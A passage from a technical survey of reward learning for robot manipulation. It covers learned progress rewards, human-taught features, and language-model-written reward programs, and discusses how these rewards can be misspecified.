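*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used about five demonstrations for each of 15 to 20 tasks in the robot's own setting, along with about 356,000 trajectories from Open X-Embodiment, a pooled collection of robot datasets. The training target for frame t of a T-frame video is t/T, or 0 if the video is paired with the wrong instruction. Since the demonstrations all succeed, *ReWiND* created failures by running part of a video backwards. For example, cutting a 100-frame video of a robot picking up a cup at frame 60 and rewinding it by 20 frames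 makes the robot seem to drop the cup, and the target rises to 0.60 and then falls to 0.40.

Progress labels also introduce a spurious correlation. In every successful video, the frame number predicts progress perfectly, so a model that knows each frame's position can ignore the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore marked the position of only the first frame. In the Meta-World simulator, robots trained with the resulting reward succeeded 79% of the time on eight new tasks, about twice the rate achieved with the best competing reward model. On a pair of real arms, an hour of training raised the average success rate over five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person still had to tell the robot when it had succeeded. The reward model also gave a low score to a successful demonstration of scrubbing a plate. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to the sponge being partly hidden and to the lack of two-armed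 robots in the Open X-Embodiment dataset.

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models, which process images and text together, to score whole episodes from 1 to 5. Their 45,000 training episodes also came mostly from successful demonstrations, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out, or by cutting the video short. On 2,831 test episodes with human-checked scores, their two models ranked first and fourth out of 22, ahead of much larger general-purpose models.

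Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out episodes predicted how well robots learned from a reward, with a correlation of 0.83 over three simulated tasks. Differences between the experiments probably explain much of the apparent conflict with Tien and colleagues. Lee and colleagues compared versions of a reward model from different stages of training, including one with no reward training at all, so accuracy varied widely. Tien and colleagues mostly compared rewards that were already very accurate. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned policies already trained on demonstrations, which should keep a robot closer to behaviour that the reward model has seen. Held-out accuracy may be useful for telling poor reward models from decent ones, but much less useful for checking that a decent one is safe to optimise.

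*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses real failures as well as invented ones. Its dataset has over a million trajectories from 21 kinds of robot body, many of them failed or clumsy. The model learns progress from successful attempts, because it's hard to say how much progress a failed attempt made at each moment. It learns preferences from pairs of attempts, since it's easy to tell that a successful attempt was better than a failed one. All training videos are cut to eight frames so that the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

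The model was tested on 976 new trajectories from three institutions, some with robots that were not in the training data. One measure was Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the model always ranks failed, mediocre and successful attempts in the right order and −1 if it always reverses them. The model scored 0.64, against 0.50 for the better of the two RoboReward models. In a test with a real arm, under 45 minutes of training with the model's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%. Training with RoboReward reached 55%, partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum score for picking up the wrong object.

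By the definition used so far, each model's output is a feature, a single number meant to measure progress on the task. Liang and colleagues' model also estimates whether the task is complete. The networks contain nothing as readable as a formula for cup tilt, and the progress score is a poor substitute for one. In the training data, a successful demonstration ends at full progress whichever route the arm took. Carrying the coffee over the laptop would presumably earn the same final score as going around it, unless the training videos mostly showed one route. A designer who wanted to protect the laptop would have to add a separate feature for that.

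### A readable reward from five demonstrations

*Beyond Pixels* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses five trajectories rather than a million. Its system, FLORA, limits what the reward can express, so that fewer wrong rewards fit the demonstrations. A person or a detection program marks the objects that matter, such as the gripper and the lid of a box, and a tracker follows points on them in three dimensions. FLORA expresses these movements relative to the objects and uses them in place of pixels, so the reward's input excludes colour, lighting and camera angle.

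In FLORA, a language model writes short programs that turn movements into a progress score, and a numerical search tunes the constants in each program. The method selects for programs whose score rises steadily through the demonstrations and that divide the task into the right stages, and it checks them on demonstrations not used for tuning. People can read which distances and thresholds the resulting program uses, so its parts are explicit features.

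The score, φ, doesn't replace the goal. FLORA adds its changes to a basic reward R that records only success or failure:

R′ = R + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Moving towards the goal earns a bonus, and moving away loses it. A robot that hovers with its cup next to the coaster gains nothing by staying there. This form of reward, called potential-based shaping, guarantees that any policy that is optimal under R′ is also optimal under R. FLORA adds bonuses for milestones while preserving this guarantee. An error in φ can therefore slow learning but can't change which behaviour is best, whereas Tien and colleagues' robots had no goal apart from the learned reward. The guarantee doesn't cover how long learning will take. If a peg jams in its hole, the robot has to pull it partway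 out, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their reward penalises this. The guarantee also covers only what R measures, so it doesn't protect a preference about the route.

After 20 minutes of training with FLORA, a real robot arm opened a box and inserted a peg in 20 of 20 attempts each. With a version of ReWiND trained on the same demonstrations, it opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times, though both reached 20 after 40 minutes. After an hour, the arm unscrewed a light bulb in 9 of 20 attempts with FLORA and in none with ReWiND. The same box-opening reward also worked in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts with a different camera angle, new positions and unfamiliar boxes.

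Five demonstrations are enough only if they are varied. In one simulated task, Xu and colleagues drew all five from one eighth of the range of starting positions. The learned reward ranked attempts well under the usual conditions, with a rank correlation of 0.89. When they moved the objects outside the training range, the correlation fell to 0.17, compared with 0.92 for a reward learned from demonstrations that covered the full range. As with the laptop that never moved, the narrow demonstrations fit several rewards, any of which could have been the right one.

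Xu and colleagues also replaced the program with a neural network trained on the same object movements. The network followed progress in successful attempts slightly better than the program but was worse at ranking attempts of mixed quality. The studies of ReWiND and Robometer contain similar comparisons, in which the researchers removed a safeguard and measured the same two abilities:

| Study | Change | Tracking progress in successful attempts | Ranking good and bad attempts |
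|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Mark the position of every frame | 0.79 → 0.85 | 0.82 → 0.71 |
| Liang and colleagues | Train on progress alone, without preferences or failures | 0.94 → 0.93 | 0.64 → 0.31 |
| Xu and colleagues | Replace the program with a neural network | 0.97 → 0.99 | 0.80 → 0.60 |

The studies report different kinds of correlation, so only the changes within a row are meaningful. In each row, the first ability stays about the same or improves while the second gets clearly worse. Successful demonstrations are easy to fit because time alone explains most of them. A reward that fits them well may still give high scores to failures, which a robot learning by trial and error produces constantly.

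Xu and colleagues conclude that the program is the decisive protection against this, but their results for moved objects are less clear-cut. Replacing the program lowered the ranking score only from 0.57 to 0.52, whereas measuring positions without reference to the objects lowered it to 0.47. At least for new positions, the choice of input seems to have mattered more than the readable program applied to it.

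## Features taught directly by a person

A robot that learns only from demonstrations has to work out from the same data what matters in the task and how much each thing matters. Some researchers separate these two problems. A person first gives input meant only to teach features, then gives a few demonstrations, corrections or preferences to set the features' weights. The methods differ in what the person has to do and whether the person must be able to name the feature.

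### Feature traces

In Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), a person teaches one feature at a time by giving feature traces, which are movements of the robot along which the feature's value should fall steadily. To teach the laptop feature, for example, the person places the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it outwards until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this from other heights and in other directions. Bobu and colleagues chose traces because people are unreliable at assigning numbers to individual states.

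The algorithm turns each trace into comparisons, since every earlier state should have a higher value than every later one. A trace of 31 states, the average in their experiments, contains 465 such pairs. A small neural network φ takes the raw state and outputs the feature's value. The probability that state s has a higher value than state s′ follows the same kind of formula as a person's choice between two trajectories:

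P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

Ordered pairs alone would allow one trace to run from 5 down to 3 and another from 2 down to 0. FERL therefore also assumes that all traces start at the same high value and end at the same low one. Any two starting states form a pair that should have equal values, and so do any two end states. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − λ Σ [log P(s ≻ s′) + log P(s′ ≻ s)]

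where the first sum covers the ordered pairs and the second covers the equal ones. If an ordered pair has values of 0.8 and 0.3, P is 0.62 and the pair adds 0.47 to the loss. With the values the wrong way round, it would add 0.97. The second sum contributes least when both values are the same and P is 0.5. Ten traces of 31 states give 4,650 ordered pairs but only 90 equal ones, so Bobu and colleagues repeat each equal pair five times and set λ to 10, which gives the two groups about the same influence.

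When a feature has no steady path from its highest value to its lowest, the person can state where a trace starts or ends as a percentage of the feature's range.

The algorithm then rescales the feature and adds it to the set. In the online version, where the robot asks for traces when β is low, the new feature starts with a weight of zero. Bobu and colleagues then have the robot use the original push to update that weight before it plans a new path. In the offline version, the set starts empty. The person teaches every feature in turn, and maximum-entropy IRL then fits the weights to a few demonstrations.

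Traces give the order of a feature's values but not how quickly they fall. If we rescale the laptop formula to run from 1 to 0, its value at 15 centimetres is 0.5. The square of that formula also falls along every trace, but its value there is 0.25. With a weight of −10, passing the laptop at that distance lowers the reward by 5 under the rescaled formula and by 2.5 under its square. A learned feature can therefore rank every state correctly and still lead the robot to make the wrong trade-off with path length.

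### How closely the taught features match

In the main test, an expert who knew the algorithm taught six features to a real JACO arm with seven joints. Four were the height, cup tilt, laptop and personal-space features described earlier. The fifth was the laptop feature again, tested with the laptop in a place the traces had not covered. The sixth was a zone covering two objects and the gap between them. The expert recorded 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for the moved laptop and the two objects.

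Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with its true formula at 10,000 states spread over the arm's reach, many of them far from any trace. They divided the mean squared error by that of an untrained network, so a score of 1 means training did not help. Errors were small with the full amount of data and generally fell as traces were added. Height and the laptop zone needed only four traces. For the two objects, the network learned the general shape from ten traces but not the detail. It did learn the detail when its input contained only the positions of the hand and the two objects, so the extra inputs were at least part of the problem.

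An engineer could have written any of these six features as a short formula. Bobu and colleagues needed such formulas to measure the error, so they tested traces on features that nobody would have had to teach. They expect more difficulty with abstract features such as comfort, which a person may not know how to demonstrate, and with features that change abruptly, such as constraints.

Choosing the inputs also took some engineering. A full description of the arm and objects has 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on all of them often picked up spurious correlations. The researchers cut the state to the 36 numbers for the positions and hand orientation described earlier, but training on both kinds together was still surprisingly difficult. Their main results come from networks that received only positions or only orientations, whichever suited the feature. With all 36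 numbers, the error was higher for every feature and rose most for personal space and the moved laptop. A likely reason is that the hand tends to turn as a person guides it away from something, so its orientation can predict the order of the states almost as well as distance does.

Bobu and colleagues tried to automate the choice of inputs. They briefly trained one network on positions and another on orientations, using half of the traces, and kept whichever did better on the other half. This picked the right inputs about 85% of the time, but a wrong pick made the feature worse. They suggest the robot could ask the person instead. Neither solution works for a feature that depends on both position and orientation, such as a tilt that matters only above the laptop.

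### Comparison with deep IRL

To find out whether taught features lead to better rewards, Bobu and colleagues compared FERL with deep IRL. In three online tasks, the robot knew two features and lacked a third. One of the known features had a true weight of zero, so the robot also had to learn to ignore it. The deep IRL network received the known features as well as the raw positions, and one full demonstration for each of FERL's traces. Since a demonstration averaged 61 states, deep IRL had about twice as much data. (The 2021 version of the study gives 39 states per trace instead of 31, which would make the difference smaller.)

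FERL's reward was closer to the true reward than deep IRL's at every amount of data. Its error also fell steadily with more traces, but deep IRL's did not with more demonstrations. When the robot planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, the ones it planned with FERL scored better under the true reward.

In the offline tasks, the reward depended on one, two or three features, all of which the robot had to learn. FERL received up to ten traces and one demonstration per feature, and deep IRL up to ten demonstrations per feature. Deep IRL eventually learned the one-feature reward, which depended only on height, but it did worse than FERL with two and three features. The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because the two methods' paths did not differ significantly in quality over all three tasks. A difference appeared only when the researchers repeated the analysis without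 the one-feature task.

Part of FERL's advantage probably comes from the states that traces cover. Someone teaching the laptop feature starts with the robot's hand directly above the laptop, where a good demonstration would never go. A trace also gives information about each state along it, whereas a demonstration reflects only the trajectory's total reward.

### Results with novices

Because of the pandemic, Bobu and colleagues ran their user study online, with 12 people using a mouse to drag a simulated arm. After practising on another feature, each person gave ten traces for height, the laptop zone and personal space. The features learned from these traces had errors much closer to those of experts using the same simulator than to those of an untrained network. The difference between novices and experts wasn't significant (p = 0.096), but a study of 12 people could easily miss a real difference.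 All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which features to teach, whereas someone using a robot at home would have to work out the missing feature alone.

When the robot lacked only one feature, rewards using the novices' features beat deep IRL, even though deep IRL had expert demonstrations from the real arm. But when all three features came from novices, FERL had no reliable advantage. The errors in three taught features add up, whereas a reward with only one taught feature uses exact formulas for the rest. Several participants blamed the mouse, and the researchers expect better results when people can guide a real arm by hand.

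### Similarity judgements

A person who gives feature traces must know which feature to teach and how to vary it. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, proposed similarity queries for people who can't break down what they care about in this way. The person looks at three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. For example, a robot might carry a cup well to the left of a laptop, well to the right of it, or over it. The left and right paths are very different, but someone who cares about the laptop will probably pick them as the most alike because both stay clear of it.

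A network turns each trajectory into a short list of feature values. If the person pairs A with B and leaves out C, the loss is

max(d(A, B) − d(A, C) + α, 0) + max(d(B, A) − d(B, C) + α, 0)

where d is the squared distance between two lists and α is a margin. Suppose each list has one value, the network currently gives A 0.2, B 0.9 and C 0.4, and α is 0.1. The two terms are then 0.55 and 0.34. Training moves A and B together and pushes C away until both terms reach zero. Since the answers do not depend on any particular task, the same features can then serve for learning many different rewards.

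SIRL was tested on a simulated robot arm, whose trajectories took 2,037 numbers to describe, and a simulated person who cared about four features. With 1,000 answers, SIRL's features predicted those four features and new preferences better than features learned from preference data or by compressing the trajectories. With 100 answers, they predicted preferences no better than the outputs of an untrained network. Untrained networks often beat networks trained on preferences, possibly because the trained ones had learned features that merely correlated with the training data.

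Ten people then answered 100 similarity queries each about a scene with two relevant features, height above the table and distance from the laptop. The researchers pooled the answers to train one shared set of features. These were about twice as predictive of the true features as an untrained network's outputs. They also improved predictions of each person's preferences (p = 0.025), though by much less than in simulation. The improvement was about the same for a person whose answers were left out of training (p = 0.043), so people may be able to use features that others have taught.

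Some participants found it hard to judge three-dimensional motion on a flat screen. Others struggled when the most similar pair depended on which of the two features they considered. If A and B stay equally low while B and C stay equally far from the laptop, the answer depends on whether the person considers height or the laptop more important. The person's weights then influence the features, which the method was designed to avoid. The researchers had also explained the two features in advance, so the study does not show whether similarity queries can reveal features that nobody has named.

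### Exploratory actions

Similarity queries and feature traces both require people to do extra work before the robot becomes useful to them. Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić (2025), in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions*, learn features from the exploring people already do when they customise a robot. In their study, 25 people designed signals for Kuri, a small wheeled robot that helped them find objects in a room. They chose sounds, head movements and videos for its screen to show, for example, that it was searching. A browser listed up to 100 options at a time, and participants could try any of them on the robot.

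The method, CLEA, treats the options a person tried as one group and the remaining options on the list as another. It forms triplets of two options from one group and one from the other, and trains on them with the same loss as SIRL. People took an average of 9 seconds to choose an option to try, compared with 27 seconds to answer a question about which of three signals was best. On average, each participant tried about 73 options in 11 minutes.

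This kind of data is easy to collect but ambiguous. Training makes the representations of two ignored sounds more similar even if one was too loud and the other too sad, or if the person never scrolled down to either. With data from enough people, some of these accidental similarities should cancel out.

To evaluate the features, Dennler and colleagues asked 42 other people to rank signals, then measured how quickly a weighted sum of the features came to match each person's favourite. They tested three kinds of signal and five sizes of feature set. A version of CLEA did best in 13 of the 15 combinations, but CLEA on its own came first only once. The other two versions also trained the network to reconstruct the signals. The results suggest that exploratory actions are a useful addition to other training signals, but are weaker evidence that exploratory actions are enough by themselves.

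The comparison shows why human data can help. Head movements that express fear and excitement have nearly the same joint angles, so a network trained to reconstruct movements places them close together, although people interpret them very differently. It is less clear whether the approach would work for a cup and a laptop. Dennler and colleagues assume that every option completes the task without errors, so a designer would first need a large library of safe arm movements. They also note that people who already know a robot well may have little reason to explore.

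### Features that depend on context

As shown earlier, a weighted sum of simple measurements can't express a preference about the laptop that applies only when the cup is full. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) propose calibrated features, in which a small network adjusts a human-readable feature to the situation.

For example, let φ be the cup's distance from the laptop, scaled from 0 directly above it to 1 far away, and let f be the fullness of the cup from 0 to 1. A suitable calibrated feature would be

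φ′ = 1 − f(1 − φ)

φ′ equals φ when the cup is full and 1 everywhere when it is empty, so with an empty cup the robot has no reason to avoid the laptop. The method learns such a relationship from examples, without anyone specifying that fullness is the relevant part of the state.

The person sees two states and says in which one the robot better respects the named feature, or that there is no difference. The loss has the same form as FERL's, with a separate term for equal pairs. The person uses equal pairs to show that the laptop does not matter when the cup is empty. Answers to ordinary preference questions then set the weights on the calibrated features.

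In simulations with a robot arm, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues compared this with networks that learned features from the preferences of 1, 10, 25 or 50 simulated people. Every method received 100 answers for learning features when one feature depended on context, or 300 when three did. The calibrated features then needed a tenth as many preference answers to reach the same accuracy, and were up to 15% more accurate after five to ten answers. The advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context. The simulations favored the method somewhat, because the true rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, the form it assumes. The method also replaced any preference question on which the simulated person saw no difference, so a real person would have to answer more questions than were counted.

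Twelve people aged 22 to 65 then taught the robot how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and how a stove's heat should affect its distance from the stove. They rated the features trained on 25, 50 or 100 of their answers above the unadjusted ones, but the ratings levelled off after 50. For distance from a person, six participants shared roughly the same preference, while the other six described five variations on it. Features pooled from many people, as in SIRL, could therefore capture what matters but apply it in the wrong situations for a particular user.

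### What the teaching costs

Only some of these studies report how long the teaching took. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' participants answered 250 questions, including 50 for practice, in sessions of 70 to 90 minutes. The sessions also included instructions and ratings, so each answer took at most about 22 seconds on average. Ratings levelled off after 50 answers per feature, which would take no more than 18 minutes at that pace. SIRL's 1,000 judgements would take about six hours at the same pace, or a little over half an hour for each of the ten participants.

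Feature traces provide more information per minute of a person's time than comparisons do, if the person can give them. Answering 4,650 comparisons one at a time would take more than a day, whereas ten traces require only ten short movements of the arm. The difference in time overstates the gain, because pairs from the same trace are largely redundant. Even so, four traces were enough to teach the laptop zone, while SIRL needed more than 100 answers before its features were useful for learning preferences.

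If an engineer can write the formula for a feature, the user spends no time teaching it and it has none of these errors. Teaching is worth the effort when a user cares about something the engineer left out, and more so if the feature will be reused in many later tasks. The FERL results support a mixed approach, with hand-written features for the obvious quantities and traces for the missing one. Teaching every feature from scratch therefore seems hard to justify with novices.

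### What a person can inspect

A person can check a FERL feature by plotting it, because the network outputs a single number for any state and that number is meant to represent one thing. In the FERL study, participants saw their learned features as coloured points in three dimensions, where an error such as a high value on the wrong side of the table would be visible. Nobody can read a 30-centimetre radius from the network's parameters, which number about 6,000 for a feature of positions. Errors are also harder to spot in a plot of a deep IRL reward, where a high value could reflect any mixture of considerations.

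The network has 27 or more inputs, though, and a plot can show only a few at a time. The researchers' two-dimensional plots average over the rest. If the laptop feature rises when the elbow is on the left and falls by the same amount when it is on the right, the average hides both errors. And if the network has learned a spot on the desk instead of the laptop, as in the earlier example, a plot reveals this only after someone moves the laptop in the simulator. Changing one input at a time can reveal a dependence that shouldn't be there, but a person has to think of the right input to change.

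Calibrated features are easier to inspect because the starting feature is readable and only the adjustment is learned. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues plotted theirs and found that some simulated features still varied with distance from the stove when the stove was off. When the cup was full, the laptop feature was also low almost everywhere instead of only near the laptop. They attribute both failures to randomly chosen questions that missed important parts of the state space. These failures did not appear in the user study, where each context had only a few possible levels.

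SIRL and CLEA produce several features at once, and the individual values need not mean anything. Both losses depend only on distances between lists of feature values. Rotating all the lists together leaves these distances unchanged, so a network could spread height and laptop distance across all six of its outputs and fit the answers equally well. A plot of one output may therefore show nothing a person would recognise. Dennler and colleagues suggest explaining such features by example, showing the user the known signals that the network places closest to a new one. With CLEA's features, people's favourite signals lay closer to earlier participants' designs, but the researchers measured this numerically and did not test whether the examples helped anyone understand the features.

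Even when a plot shows an error in a taught feature, correcting it takes more work than correcting a formula. An engineer can widen the laptop zone in a formula by changing 0.3 to 0.4, but widening it in a taught feature requires someone to give new traces that end further out, retrain the network, and check that the rest of the feature has not changed.

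## Language models that write the whole reward function

A large language model can write a reward as an ordinary program from a sentence about the task, so the user doesn't have to teach features. In most of this research, the model writes the features, the weights, and the constants inside the features all at once.

### From a task description to reward code

The model receives the task in words, such as "carry the cup to the shelf and keep it away from the laptop", along with a list of the simulator's variables. It returns a program like this constructed one:

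```python
def compute_reward(hand_pos, cup_axis_z, goal_pos, laptop_pos):
    # Features
    goal_dist = norm(hand_pos - goal_pos)
    tilt = 1 - cup_axis_z
    laptop_zone = max(0, 0.3 - norm(hand_pos[:2] - laptop_pos[:2]))

    # Weights: -1, -2 and -4
    parts = {
        "goal": -1.0 * goal_dist,
        "tilt": -2.0 * tilt,
        "laptop": -4.0 * laptop_zone,
    }
    return sum(parts.values()), parts
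```

The features are `goal_dist`, `tilt` and `laptop_zone`, and their weights are −1, −2 and −4. The model also has to choose the 0.3, a constant inside one of the features. `cup_axis_z` is the cosine of the cup's angle from the vertical, and `[:2]` keeps the two horizontal coordinates. The program can use only the variables on the list, so if the simulator doesn't track the laptop, the model can't write a working laptop feature, however the task is worded.

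A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on this reward in simulation. At intervals during training, the system records the success rate and the average value of each part, and it passes these figures back to the language model with a prompt for a better version. For example, if the goal part stays at −0.6 while the laptop part stays near zero, the robot is probably keeping away from the shelf as well as the laptop, and the model might lower the laptop weight or shrink the 0.3.

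### Three designs from 2023

Yu, Gileadi and colleagues, in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, gave the language model the least freedom. Their reward has the form

R = −Σ wᵢ · nᵢ(rᵢ)

Each rᵢ is the difference between a quantity and its target, such as the robot's body height minus its target height. The function nᵢ turns this difference into a penalty, which is zero when the difference is zero. People wrote these terms in advance, and GPT-4 chose the targets and weights.

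GPT-4 did this in two steps. It first filled in a template describing the motion, then translated the description into calls to ready-made functions. For a robot dog told to stand on two feet, the description put the torso at a height of 0.7 metres and a pitch of 90 degrees, with the front feet 0.7 metres off the ground. Yu and colleagues used a planner instead of training a policy. The planner searched for a good motion again at every control step, so a user could see the result at once and ask for a change. The system reliably handled about 90% of 17 tasks for a simulated robot dog and a simulated arm with a dexterous hand, compared with 50% for a baseline in which the language model combined ready-made skills.

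As with any hand-written feature set, GPT-4 can't penalise closeness to the laptop if no term measures it.

In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) let GPT-4 write the features too. They described each simulated scene as a set of Python classes and supplied helper functions for distances and rotations. In some trials, they also gave GPT-4 an expert-written reward for the most similar other task as an example. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, the generated rewards trained policies about as well as expert-written rewards, or better. The comparison slightly favoured the expert rewards, because Xie and colleagues had tuned the training settings for them.

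Xie and colleagues also let people comment on videos of the trained robot. A four-legged robot told to lie down ended up on its back, and a one-sentence comment describing the correct orientation of its torso led to a reward that fixed this. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments could raise the success rate from zero to nearly 100%, though they helped less when the first draft of the reward was poor. The researchers wrote the comments themselves. They looked only at the videos and learning curves, as an ordinary user would, but they knew what a useful comment looks like.

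*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed the templates and examples. It gives GPT-4 general advice on writing rewards and the part of the simulator's source code that defines its variables. The paper reports that Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of 29 tasks, which covered 10 kinds of robot, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% includes ties, because it counts the 24 tasks on which Eureka matched or exceeded the human level. These were all nine tasks from one benchmark and 15 of 20 from another.

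All three studies used GPT-4 as it was in 2023, so these figures are now a historical baseline for what language models can do.

### How Eureka searches

Eureka samples 16 reward programs from GPT-4 with the same prompt, trains a policy on each program that runs, and scores the policies. It then returns the best program to GPT-4 with its training record, and GPT-4 writes 16 new versions. Ma and colleagues ran five rounds per search and five searches per task, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task.

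Sampling 16 programs per round makes it likely that at least one will run. Even if half of all programs failed, independently of one another, all 16 would fail only about once in 65,000 rounds. Revising programs helped more than sampling extra ones. When Ma and colleagues sampled 32 first drafts instead of running two rounds of 16, the best draft did worse than the best reward from the two rounds. Removing the record of each part's values also lowered the average score on the first benchmark by 28.6%.

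Eureka's prompt also includes advice on using this record. If a part of the reward hardly changes during training, the model should consider rescaling, rewriting or discarding it. This makes sense for a part meant to guide learning. But if the laptop stands a little to one side of the robot's usual route, the laptop penalty will be zero throughout training, and by the same advice the model should consider deleting it.

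Eureka's search also needs a way to score each policy, and it uses the task score that each benchmark's designers have already written. For a robot opening a cabinet, the score is 1 if the door has opened past 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For a running humanoid, the score is the distance covered at each step. So a person still has to define success in code, and Eureka looks for a reward that makes success easier to learn.

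The search can discard a reward term for anything the task score doesn't measure. Suppose the score for the cup task is 1 when the cup reaches the shelf. One candidate reward penalises passing over the laptop and another doesn't. If the detour makes the task slightly harder to learn, the search keeps the second candidate, even if the user's instruction was to avoid the laptop.

A small study by Ma and colleagues suggests that this happens in practice. A person guided the rewards for the running humanoid with written comments instead of the task score. Twenty people then compared videos of the result with videos of the humanoid trained on Eureka's best reward. A large majority preferred the humanoid trained with comments. It ran a little more slowly, but its gait was steadier, which the task score did not measure.

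The task score can also make up for a bad description. Ma and colleagues used the benchmarks' official descriptions where possible, and some of these are muddled. In the description of DoorOpenInward, the robot has to close an open door, but the score records a success when the distance between the door handles exceeds 0.5, so the doors presumably have to open. A reward that followed the description would score badly, and the search would discard it. Without a score, the user would have discovered the mistake by watching the robot.

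### Later search methods

Training hundreds of policies takes a lot of computation. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system meant to avoid most of that training. CARD prompts a language model for one reward program at a time and has it revised twice. Before training on a revised reward, CARD applies it to recorded attempts and checks whether successful attempts score higher per step than failed ones. If too few successful attempts do, CARD skips the training and sends the language model a comparison of two attempts.

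CARD used about 14,000 tokens (the units in which models process text) per task, compared with about 663,000 for Eureka. CARD's rewards worked about as well as, or better than, expert-written ones on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks.

The check compares average reward per step because episodes usually end on success, so failed attempts last longer and can collect more reward in total. But a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises the total. If a success takes 20 steps at 0.6 per step and a failure lasts 100 steps at 0.3, the reward function passes the check even though the failure collects 30 and the success only 12. This is the same problem as the cup hovering by its coaster, and CARD would find it only once training began.

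In the main version of *REvolve* (2024), people judge the behaviour that each reward produces, and their judgements replace the written task score. GPT-4 then creates new rewards from a population of existing ones, either by changing one or by combining two. If one candidate has a good laptop term and another has a good tilt term, a combination can keep both. The tests include autonomous driving, where "good driving" is hard to write as a score, just as Abbeel and Ng had found it hard to write as a reward.

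Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, changed how the search chooses which reward to revise. Eureka always continues from the best one, which can lead to a dead end. RF-Agent keeps every reward in a tree, in which each revision branches off from the version it came from, and picks the branch with the highest value of

Q + λ(√(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + v)

Q is the rescaled value of the branch, based on the scores of its rewards. N and n count the visits to the parent and to this branch, and v is the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. After 10 visits to the parent, the square root is 1.55 for a branch with 2 visits and 0.77 for one with 8. With λ = 0.5 and equal v, the search picks the less explored branch unless its Q is at least 0.39 lower. λ shrinks over time, so the search concentrates more on the branches with the best scores.

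Liu, Wang and colleagues designed *MLREF* (August 2026) to stop good features from disappearing when the model rewrites a whole program. It stores each reward term as a named module with its own description and code, and each reward is a weighted sum of selected modules. The model can add, delete, modify or rewrite modules. If every new version performs much worse than the best so far, the system returns to the previous set of modules.

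MLREF sets each module's weight using the language model's assessment of the module and the correlation between the module's value and the task score during training. The correlation provides evidence only about the task score, so it would add little weight to a laptop penalty that has no effect on whether the cup reaches the shelf.

### Errors in generated rewards

*Auto MC-Reward* (2023), a study of rewards for Minecraft, distinguishes errors that break the program from errors of meaning, where the program runs but rewards the wrong thing.

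Errors that break the program are common but easy to catch. Sun and colleagues measured how often generated rewards failed to run:

| System | Programs that failed to run |
|---|---|
| Language to Rewards | 6% |
| CARD | 12% |
| Eureka | 17% |
| Text2Reward | 48% |

Language to Rewards did best because the model only had to fill in numbers for existing functions. Text2Reward's programs often used undefined variables or ignored the required template. Xie and colleagues had reported a much lower Text2Reward error rate of 10%, which fell to almost zero when the model received the error messages and tried again. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different prompts, so such rates are weak evidence of how a system performs in general.

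Errors of meaning are harder to find. The sample reward that Ma and colleagues print to show how Eureka improves its code contains several. It is for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation:

- **A wrong sign.** The first version adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the hand earns more by moving away. The revised version corrects this.
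- **A penalty with the wrong shape.** The revision adds a penalty for turning the object faster than 0.5. But the penalty is exp(−5(v − 0.5)), which shrinks as the speed v rises. After weighting, a speed of 0.6 costs 0.12 and a speed of 1.5 costs only 0.001.
- **A faulty measure of rotation.** The code compares two quaternions, lists of four numbers that describe an orientation. A quaternion and its negative describe the same orientation, but the formula treats them as completely different. A perfectly placed object can therefore earn almost nothing for its rotation.

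Anyone who knows the geometry can find these errors in a few minutes, but the names in the code are misleading. A reader who sees `angular_velocity_penalty` will probably assume that it discourages fast turning. The search keeps whichever program trained the best policy and doesn't examine the code, so faulty or irrelevant terms remain if they did no harm in training.

Missing variables can also lead a model to guess. Sun and colleagues show three successive rewards for turning a lock. The first has only a comment in place of a rotation term, because the model had found no variable for rotation. In the second, the model assumes that the first number of the lock's quaternion rises as the lock turns anticlockwise, and a code comment labels this a placeholder. If the quaternion's scalar part comes first, that number is highest when the lock has not turned and falls equally whichever way it turns.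 This revision did not change the success rate. The third version drops the rotation term and adds a bonus of 10 for reaching the goal position, after which the success rate rose sharply.

The weights in this example changed even more than the features. Over the three versions, the weight on distance went from −1 to −0.5 to −0.1. With the final weights, being 10 centimetres away reduces the reward by 0.01 per step, a thousandth of the success bonus. That balance helped the robot learn to turn the lock. But a model that adjusts weights this way has no information about how much a person minds each thing. If it added a success bonus of 10 to the cup example, tipping the cup by 60 degrees would reduce the reward by only a tenth of the bonus. Other methods therefore let the language model propose features but set the weights from human data.

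More revision does not always help. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a third revision greatly improved performance on two difficult tasks but made it considerably worse on two others.

Results also vary a good deal by chance. MLREF's final reward for turning an object with a simulated hand averaged 11.75 consecutive successes over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.69, so some runs probably came close to failing. Selecting a reward based on one training run is therefore risky. If each of 16 mediocre rewards has a 10% chance of a lucky result, there is an 81% chance that at least one will look good. Liu and colleagues saw a similar problem when they removed parts of MLREF. The search often chose rewards that scored well at the time but did worse when used to train new policies.

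### How strong is the human baseline?

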